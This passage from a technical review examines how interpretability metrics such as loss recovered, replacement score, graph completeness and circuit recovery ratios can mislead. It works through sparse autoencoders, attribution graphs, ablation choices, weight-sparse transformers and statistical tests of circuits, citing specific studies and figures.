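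Their explanation is that the SAE filters out parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction. To test this, they split the error term into a part along the gradient of the prediction and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction. Adding the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33, and adding the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11. The net increase of 0.22 is close to the 0.20 difference in loss between the reconstruction and the original, which is consistent with their explanation.

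The filtering's effect on predictions is less impressive than the score. On tokens where the model's top prediction was right, the loss fell by 0.44, and where it was wrong, the loss rose by 0.14. The reconstruction seems to make the model more confident in whatever it was already going to predict. With changes of this size, the average loss falls only if the top prediction is right on more than about one token in four, so the same dictionary could score below 1 on harder text.

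A dictionary that makes the model more confident has changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The KL divergence from the original model was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for an ordinary SAE (presumably summed over many tokens). When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the original model's predictions, the divergence fell to 98 and loss recovered dropped from 1.03 to 0.99. They treat this as evidence about what caused the effect, but it also means that the version with lower loss recovered was more faithful to the original model.

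### The same score from different features

Two dictionaries with different features can also preserve the model's predictions about equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million.

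They then checked whether the smaller-data SAE and the reference SAE had learned the same features. An algorithm paired each feature in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference SAE to maximise the overall similarity of the paired directions, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The table gives the results for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B.

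| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The two features in a weaker pair could have different meanings. In one pair, the feature trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

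The loss recovered scores are similar partly because the baseline is again distant. A score of 0.993 leaves 0.007 unrecovered and 0.995 leaves 0.005, so the SAE trained on less data increases the loss by roughly 40 per cent more. That ReLU SAE also had around 1,300 to 1,400 features active on each token, which makes good reconstruction easy. But by 50 million tokens the reported scores are equal, and most features still fail the strict test.

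The shared percentages need a reference point too. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learned substantially different features, so even two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would probably not share everything. The agreement in the table may, on the other hand, be flattering. In two of the three example pairs they print, the features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless both SAEs started from the same random values. Some of the matching may then be left over from initialisation. (Dictionaries with parts that stay random, a topic of a later section, also score well on common tests.)

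A group of features depends on the dictionary it came from. Another dictionary with the same loss recovered might yield a different group for the same behaviour, and loss recovered gives no reason to prefer either.

### Attribution graphs and the local replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which use whole-dictionary replacement to analyse single predictions. The method starts with a *replacement model*, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP and attention is unchanged.

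Without any correction, the transcoder's errors at one layer change the input to the next and can build up. A simple test is how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's. The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues matched the original on roughly nine tokens in ten. A cross-layer transcoder is likely to agree less often, because it has to imitate each MLP in full rather than just a change to it.

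Researchers get around this by building a *local replacement model* for one prompt. They record the error term at every layer and token position, add it back as a constant, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then exactly matches the original model's, but it would do so with any dictionary, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the model's behaviour. Even a transcoder that always outputs zero would produce an exact match, because the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP. The match is also guaranteed only while the prompt and the feature strengths are unchanged. If a researcher changes a feature's strength, the error terms and attention patterns stay at their recorded values, whereas in the original model they might change.

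The nodes in this local model's graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logit of the predicted token. Each arrow represents the direct linear effect of one node on another.

### Replacement score and graph completeness

Since the output is exact whatever the dictionary, the useful measure is how much of the graph runs through features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the definitions, which follow Ameisen and colleagues. If A(v,u) is the direct effect of node u on node v, the first step turns the effects on each node into shares that add up to 1:

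Â(v,u) = |A(v,u)| / (sum of |A(v,u′)| over all nodes u′)

Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of that path, and adding up all the paths from u to the logit t gives the total influence B(t,u). Every path starts at either a token or an error term, so the influence from these two sources adds up to 1. The *replacement score* is the tokens' part of it:

replacement score = sum of B(t,e) over all tokens e

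Only paths that run from the prompt to the prediction without starting at an error term count towards it. *Graph completeness* is more lenient and looks at one step at a time. If f(v) is the share of node v's input that doesn't come from error terms, then

graph completeness = (sum of B(t,v) × f(v)) / (sum of B(t,v))

where v runs over the features and the logit, and the logit has a weight of 1. It is a weighted average of f.

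Suppose the graph is a single chain from a token through two features to the logit. The logit gets 0.9 of its input from the later feature, that feature gets 0.8 from the earlier one, and the earlier one gets 0.7 from the token. Error terms supply the rest. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The weights for graph completeness are 1, 0.9 and 0.72, so it is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 0.81

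The gap between the two scores grows with the number of steps. If every node in a five-step chain gets 0.9 of its input from the previous node, graph completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.59.

These values are close to those Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They compared four ways of controlling how many features are active. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Per-layer TopK keeps the same number of features active in every layer, while cross-layer TopK, their own proposal, lets the layers share one total. Cross-layer BatchTopK also shares the total across tokens during training.

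| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best case, 38 per cent of the influence on the prediction starts at error terms, although graph completeness is 0.90. A paper that reports only the completeness score makes the graph look much more complete than it is. The scores are averages over 100 prompts for which the model predicted the right token, and they might be lower for prompts where it predicts the wrong one.

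*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B, but the dictionaries and prompts also differ, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

Neither score directly measures how good the features are. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths through which influence can flow. Shorter paths also raise the replacement score. If a dictionary compressed the five-step chain above into two steps with the same 0.9 at each, the score would rise from 0.59 to 0.81 without better reconstruction.

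Cross-layer transcoders could do this because an early feature can write directly to every later MLP output. In the cross-layer TopK dictionary, the last layer averaged only 0.9 active features of its own, and features from earlier layers supplied part of its output. If the real model computes that output in several stages, the graph would show a shortcut that doesn't exist in the model, and both scores could still be high.

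The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, because those patterns are held fixed. Draye and colleagues list this as a limitation of their library. A behaviour that depends mainly on attending to the right word could have a high replacement score even though its graph misses the most important step.

### What the error terms contain

Error terms mattered in both the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues and the crosscoder study. Some researchers call the unexplained part of activations "dark matter", and Shi and colleagues list it among the documented failures of methods for recovering features.

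If the error consists of features that the dictionary was too small to include, larger dictionaries should eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues found signs that this won't be enough. They fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 128 active features per token, it works out at roughly

unexplained variance = 2.1 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. For 16 million features this gives 0.23, and 0.18 of that would remain however large the dictionary became. The constant is an extrapolation, but including one made the fit substantially better. Gao and colleagues had not expected it. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure that sparse features don't capture, or in the extreme case unstructured noise.

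Using more active features lowers the constant slightly but reduces sparsity. Larger dictionaries reduce the remaining part slowly. For the cross-layer transcoders of Zhuo and colleagues, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

The size of an error also doesn't determine its effect on the prediction. In ScopeSAE, the error term was less aligned with the gradient of the prediction than a random vector, and removing most of it lowered the loss. Adding back the small part along the gradient lowered the loss further, so that part carried useful information. In the Qwen graphs, the transcoders left more than a quarter of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained, but error terms supplied only about a tenth of the input to an average node.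 Much of the error may therefore be irrelevant to a given prediction. We can't tell from a graph whether the rest is noise or a part of the mechanism that the features missed.

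## The same circuit scored in different ways

Every recovery ratio depends on which of many methods the researcher uses to switch units off. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders rescored other researchers' published circuits using different methods. Most of the evidence on this question comes from circuits of attention heads and connections rather than sparse features, but researchers who score groups of features use the same ratio and have to make the same choices.

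### Six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of unit | layers, attention heads, neurons, sparse features |
| Component | a unit's whole output (node), one connection between two units (edge), a full path from input to output (branch) |
| Replacement value | zero, an average, the value from another input, noise |
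| Token positions | all of them, or only those outside the positions the circuit specifies |
| Direction | damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had used the same combination.

Switching off a node changes what it sends to every later unit, while switching off an edge changes what it sends to only one of them. It also matters which prompt the researcher runs. If they run the clean prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If they run the corrupted prompt and insert the circuit's clean values, units outside the circuit can also receive those values and pass them on.

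The main test case was the 26-head name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when they mean-ablated nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent when the ablation took the circuit's token positions into account. That version is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Scores across the combinations ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent.

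The score also changed when the ablation stayed the same. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first. Averaging the ratios of individual prompts gave a much higher score than taking the ratio of the averages. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

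*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives exact recovery ratios for several circuits under three replacement values. In the Docstring task, a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC automatically removes connections one at a time, keeping each removal only if it changes the output little. Edge Pruning learns a mask over connections. The last column uses optimal ablation, explained below.

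| Circuit | Task | Mean | Other input | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 26 heads | names | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | names | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 edges | names | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | names | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| ACDC, 129 edges | docstring | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| ACDC, 52 edges | docstring | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |

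The scoring method can change which circuit ranks higher. With mean ablation, the 52-edge docstring circuit looks nearly perfect and the 129-edge one looks poor, but with values from another input, the larger circuit scores higher. Depending on the method, Edge Pruning's circuit either reproduces the model's preference almost exactly or overshoots it by half.

Some of these differences have a good reason. Miller and colleagues studied a task in which Pythia-2.8B names which of three sports a famous player plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used values from another prompt instead, it was never right, because the other prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model answered for that player. The published circuit also got no answers right under this ablation. The researchers who found it only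 wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute them.

The effect is clearer in a tiny transformer whose weights were written by a compiler, so its program is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one connection only to carry the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt has no effect, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the positions, and the connection looks essential. Either resulting circuit can be right, depending on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher also chooses an ablation.

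This justifies the difference between zero and mean ablation, but not the effect of the number of reference sentences or the order of averaging, since neither changes the task in any way a researcher would intend.

### Replacement values and optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a unit. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the unit carried about the current input, which is what an ablation should measure. *Spoofing* is the effect of the replacement value itself, which can give later layers false information or combine with the remaining activations into a state that never occurred in training.

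Each common replacement can spoof the rest of the model. Zeros and noise can take a model far from its normal activity. An average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, if a head writes +3 for one kind of subject and −3 for the other, its average is 0, which it never writes. A value from another input is always realistic by itself, but it may conflict with the rest of the model's activity. One head may indicate that "Gary" is the repeated name while the rest of the model is processing a sentence about John. Pairing each prompt with a similar one reduces the conflict, because most of the words match. But the replacement then depends on the original prompt and can carry information about it, so it deletes less.

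Li and Janson's proposal is to use the constant that does the least harm. If A is the unit, M(X) the model's normal output on a prompt X, and M(X; A = a) its output with the unit fixed at a, they choose

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X; A = a), M(X))

where L is a loss that measures how far the two outputs differ. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the average. No replacement that ignores the input can do better. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. The extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing, because the optimal constant deletes just as much information.

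They measured this on attention heads and MLPs in the name-completion task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, at least two-thirds of the importance measured by the usual methods comes from the replacement value.

That makes optimal ablation a good measure of how much the model depends on a unit. Its score for a small circuit is harder to interpret, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with constants trained to make the circuit match the model. These constants carry no information about a particular prompt, but they can supply whatever the prompts have in common and put the circuit's units in a state where they work well. A good score therefore reflects both the circuit and its tuned constants. The score can still be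 lower than under mean ablation. The hand-found name-completion circuit scores 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.956 under mean ablation, because Zhang and colleagues trained the constants to match the model's full output, not to raise the logit difference.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied both how the circuit was found and how it was measured. He crossed seven choices: the objective used to find the circuit, the ablation, the type of corrupted prompt, the score, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. The task was again name completion in GPT-2 small.

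Of the 18,480 planned combinations, 2,640 were lost because one of the seven search objectives crashed in the software library. Another 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the remaining 7,561 produced one each. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing where in the model the computation happens and how many components share it.

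| Statement | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| early layers, many components | 41.1% |
| late layers, few components | 28.5% |
| seven other statements | 30.4% |

Two analyses drawn at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The two most common statements contradict each other about the same behaviour in the same model. Using the same score in every analysis reduces the disagreement to 59.4 per cent, a larger reduction than standardising any other single choice. The choice of random sample has little effect.

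Much of the disagreement is about size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. In those remaining cases, the two analyses place the behaviour in different parts of the model. Differences in size also make the circuits seem to overlap less than they do. The median pair shares only 4 per cent of the edges that appear in either circuit, but by this measure a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one shares only 0.1 per cent.

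Mahale checked whether the circuits get the same prompts right and wrong, to test the defence that different sets of edges might carry out the same computation, so that it wouldn't matter which set an analysis found. The circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts. That is about what chance would produce, because two circuits that are each right on 72 per cent of prompts agree on 0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60 of them if their successes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

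This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but many of them are also poor circuits. A third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51 per cent of prompts, which is no better than chance when choosing between two names. Two circuits that can't do the task are not rival explanations of how the model does it. The selection also favours such circuits, because just over half of the 7,561 analyses used comprehensiveness, which scores the damage from removing the circuit. A group can pass that test by containing one necessary step. The result for large circuits is more worrying, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even when accuracy reached 95 per cent, so circuits that do the task well fail on different prompts.

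Mahale counts a statement as fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agree on it, and no statement came close to that threshold. The study covers one model and one task, and it leaves out optimal ablation, which the library doesn't offer.

### The faithfulness target

A researcher who fixes every other choice still has to decide how much recovery is enough. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows that this decision can change which of two models looks simpler. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small in two ways on the same billion tokens. The standard model was trained normally, while the robust model was also trained on inputs whose embeddings an attack had shifted slightly to make prediction harder. Both then completed names correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

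The table gives the smallest tested number of edges that reached each recovery ratio.

| Recovery ratio | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at a recovery target of 0.70, but at 0.95 the robust model's circuit is one-eighth the size of the standard model's. The standard model scores higher on the area under the whole recovery curve, with 0.87 compared to 0.60 for the robust model.

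The robust advantage at 0.90 and 0.95 is better supported than the standard advantage at 0.70. The robust advantage appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and in another pair trained on different text. The standard advantage is a single step on a coarse grid, and it reversed in that other pair. Elimadi also argues that a group recovering less than 0.85 isn't a circuit, so comparing sizes below that level means little. By that rule, the labelled feature circuits in the earlier section on next-word predictions, most of which recovered about a fifth of the behaviour, wouldn't count as circuits.

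Elimadi also counted the SAE features active at the relevant positions in the name-completion prompts, finding 1,196 in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. The lower count could be read as a sign of a simpler mechanism. That reading holds at a target of 0.95, but at 0.85 there is no difference between the models.

### New samples, new wording and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) keeps the measurement the same and changes the prompts. With a new sample of sentences of the same kind, integrated gradients can return a noticeably different circuit. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to how the method weights its slopes. It moves the input from corrupted to clean in equal steps and gives each step's slope equal weight, although a unit's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their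 method, *conductance*, weights each slope by the actual change in activation. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 4 to 5 in two steps, with slopes of 1 and then 0. Integrated gradients gives (5/2) × (1 + 0) = 2.5, while conductance gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4, which is the true effect. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found with conductance overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with integrated gradients.

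Rewording the prompts is a harder problem. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped heavily, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A circuit found by averaging over templates may therefore mix several mechanisms. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task, because a task can be worded in endless ways.

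They are less concerned about the huge differences between single prompts. For one agreement sentence, they searched for a circuit specific to it and measured |1 − R|, the distance of its recovery ratio from 1. This distance was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 with more edges, which means a recovery ratio near 81 or −79. The increase comes mostly from a denominator close to zero, as in the earlier examples, rather than from the circuit becoming about 300 times worse. The extreme values occur on prompts where the full model barely changes its preference between the clean and the corrupted input. On those prompts, the difference between the circuit's score and the model's, before division, tends to be smaller.

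Division is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak preference, the estimated importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size contains a smaller share of it. When the preference is strong, a few important edges contribute much more, while the others change little. Close agreement on a single input is weak evidence that a circuit is good, because adding the next few edges may remove that agreement. A very bad score is also weak evidence about the circuit's quality if the model had almost no preference to recover.

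Wu and colleagues therefore want scoring to be lenient on prompts where the model is nearly undecided. This is reasonable when judging whether a circuit captures a strong preference. But the model is also more likely to be wrong on those prompts, so lenient scoring could hide a circuit's failure to explain the model's mistakes.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely gets name completion wrong, so an average over prompts mostly measures its successes. Zhang and colleagues split the prompts by whether the full model is right or wrong, and count how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model in each group. If the model wrongly answers "John", the circuit must also answer "John" to count as a match.

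Their test pool had 100,000 prompts, and the model was wrong on 884. They scored the circuits on all 884 mistakes and on 10,000 of the correct answers. These are the results under mean ablation for the name-completion circuits from the earlier table:

| Circuit | Correct answers reproduced | Mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
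| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 per cent of all prompts and has a recovery ratio of 0.956, but when the model makes a mistake, the circuit usually gives the right answer. It is a better account of how to do the task than of GPT-2 small's behaviour. The three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so rewarding right answers does not explain why agreement is lower on those mistakes.

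The gap arises only partly because mistakes are rare in the data used to find these circuits. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the weight in an ACDC search, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38 per cent of the examples used in the search. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges still reproduced 80.3 per cent of the correct answers but only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

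In some settings, near-ties better explain the gap between how often a circuit reproduces the model's correct answers and how often it reproduces its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. For Llama-3.1 8B on the science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.0 per cent of all correct answers but only 46.7 per cent of the undecided ones, which was lower than its 54.9 per cent for mistakes. There, the circuit was bad at near-ties in general. In name completion, however, the gap remained for every circuit after this matching, so the circuits were missing something specific to the mistakes.

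To find what the hand-found circuit was missing, they searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position, and added 63. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the mistakes. They also pushed the original circuit's output towards the repeated name until it lost the same number of correct answers, which reproduced 20.4 per cent. The 63 additions therefore did more than make the circuit wrong more often.

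The object being given, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", affects which name the model picks, and this is part of what the published 26-head diagram leaves out. Some of the added heads read the object, and their output changes how strongly other heads suppress the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information these added heads took from the object with the information they would take from "snack", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. When they also held the suppressing heads' output fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

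Reproducing mistakes is still only a necessary test, since a circuit could arrive at the same wrong name by a different route.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

A circuit's score may be high because the search built a solution out of parts that the model uses differently. The clearest evidence comes from tests on models designed to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and researchers can read the model's own neurons without a feature dictionary or an error term.

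To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues chose a task with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They trained an on-or-off mask over neurons and the other small units to keep both the task loss and the circuit small. Units that were switched off were fixed at their average value over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. Averaged over 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general prediction loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing the circuits from otherwise intact models severely harmed performance.

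The best support comes from testing a prediction about the whole model. In one circuit, the model computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

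A later replication with weight-sparse models trained on simple stories confirmed that such models usually have smaller circuits. It also found four signs that pruning can misrepresent what the model does.

Pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task that no model had learned to do. In the real task, the model continues a sentence like "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct token is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The nonsense circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, and gave the right token more than 95 per cent of the time. The mask can therefore create a behaviour by switching off selected parts of the model.

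Pruning can also change where a head attends. In one pronoun circuit, a head attends strongly from the last word to the name in the original model, but after pruning it attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it keeps only value units that are nearly inactive except on names, so attending to the other words has little effect. A diagram of the pruned circuit would therefore not show how the original model finds the name.

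Single units also behaved differently in the pruned circuit. One looked like a question detector there, with negative activity on questions and near-zero activity elsewhere, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. This is a serious problem for anyone who labels units by their behaviour inside the circuit.

The last test used new prompts in which both names had the same gender. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name would work equally well. The full model was right on 81 per cent of the same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starts and the order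 of the data, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits were wrong on nearly all the same-gender prompts. The circuits followed different rules, and the task loss didn't distinguish those that matched the model from those that didn't.

Part of the effect comes from *layer normalisation*, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies the small signal that is left. Holding the scales at the original model's values made the circuits much larger, and it improved their answers on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in another.

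Unlike the original method, the replication switched units off by setting them to zero rather than to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but the replication's author accepts that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun task took around 100 nodes. The findings show that a smaller circuit with a lower loss can be a worse explanation. Because of the difference in method, they don't show that the quotation-mark or bracket circuits are wrong, and they are little evidence against training sparse models.

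Researchers who break models down by their weights instead of their activations have also found that, with enough units to switch off, a search can pick a set whose harmful effects cancel out. They suggest switching off random subsets of the units outside the circuit, or subsets chosen by an adversary to break it, since a circuit that depends on such a cancellation should then fail. An unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so they make it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

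Wu and colleagues used the sparse models that OpenAI released to test whether sparsity leads a model to use one circuit for every wording of a task. Circuits for different wordings overlapped more as the models became sparser, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks also increased, by about as much as it did for different wordings of the quotation-mark task. The increase may therefore mean only that a model with few weights reuses them for many purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by studying the weights one at a time, because a circuit shows what a weight does on one set of prompts, and the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

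## Comparisons with random groups, other tasks and other units

If a search can find a circuit even for a task that no model has learned, a high recovery ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how other groups would score. The simplest comparison is with a random group. Researchers have also compared feature groups with groups found for other tasks, groups of neurons, and features from dictionaries left partly random.

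### Random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues turn such comparisons into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the data would be very unlikely under it. They tested six circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLPs. Two come from compiled transformers like the one in the previous section, so the right circuit is known. Two more, the docstring circuit and an induction circuit, come from small attention-only models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley"). The last two, the name-completion circuit and a greater-than circuit, come from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

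To build a random circuit, the team traced random paths from the model's input to its output and added them until the circuit had enough connections. The null hypothesis of the *sufficiency* test is that the candidate is closer than a random circuit to the full model in less than 90 per cent of comparisons, where "closer" means a smaller squared difference in the behaviour score. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the candidate must beat at least 96 of them to pass.

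The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30 per cent of the model's connections, and the two GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits with 90 per cent. A random circuit is easier to beat than its size suggests, because even at 90 per cent it almost certainly lacks something important. If every connection had an independent 90 per cent chance of being included, a random circuit would contain all of a given 50 connections only 0.5 per cent of the time. Claudia Shi's team therefore also estimated how often a random circuit contains the whole candidate circuit. If the candidate is the only part of the model that can do the task, random circuits should match its performance about as often as they contain it. The curves for these two frequencies roughly agreed, more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

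Random circuits are also a weak baseline for a circuit found by search, because they aren't optimised for the task. The pronoun circuits in the previous section that followed the wrong rule matched the model on the prompts used for pruning, so they would probably have beaten random circuits on those prompts too. Beating random circuits rules out luck, but the search may still have constructed a solution rather than found the one the model uses.

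The test for *partial necessity* has the null hypothesis that removing the candidate circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from outside the candidate, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model. For name completion and greater-than, removing the circuit took the model further from its original scores than removing everything did, which roughly corresponds to a complement recovery below 0. This happened when the removed parts were given values from corrupted prompts, but not when they were set to zero. The team concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

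The other three tests are stricter, and a circuit passes them if the data do *not* reject the null hypothesis.

- *Equivalence*: the circuit scores higher than the full model on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts.
- *Independence*: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt carries no information about the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one does, in over 90 per cent of comparisons. To get irrelevant connections, the team added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new connections.

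| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the main results list it as a pass, while an appendix lists it as a failure, with fewer than half of its connections significant. The failures on minimality were substantial, since the greater-than circuit could lose about half of its connections, and the name-completion circuit about a fifth, without becoming less faithful.

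The equivalence test is a strange measure of faithfulness because it depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. The name-completion circuit beat the model on 24 per cent of prompts and the other three circuits did so on 3 to 10 per cent, so all four failed. But a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would also fail, while one that scored 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass.

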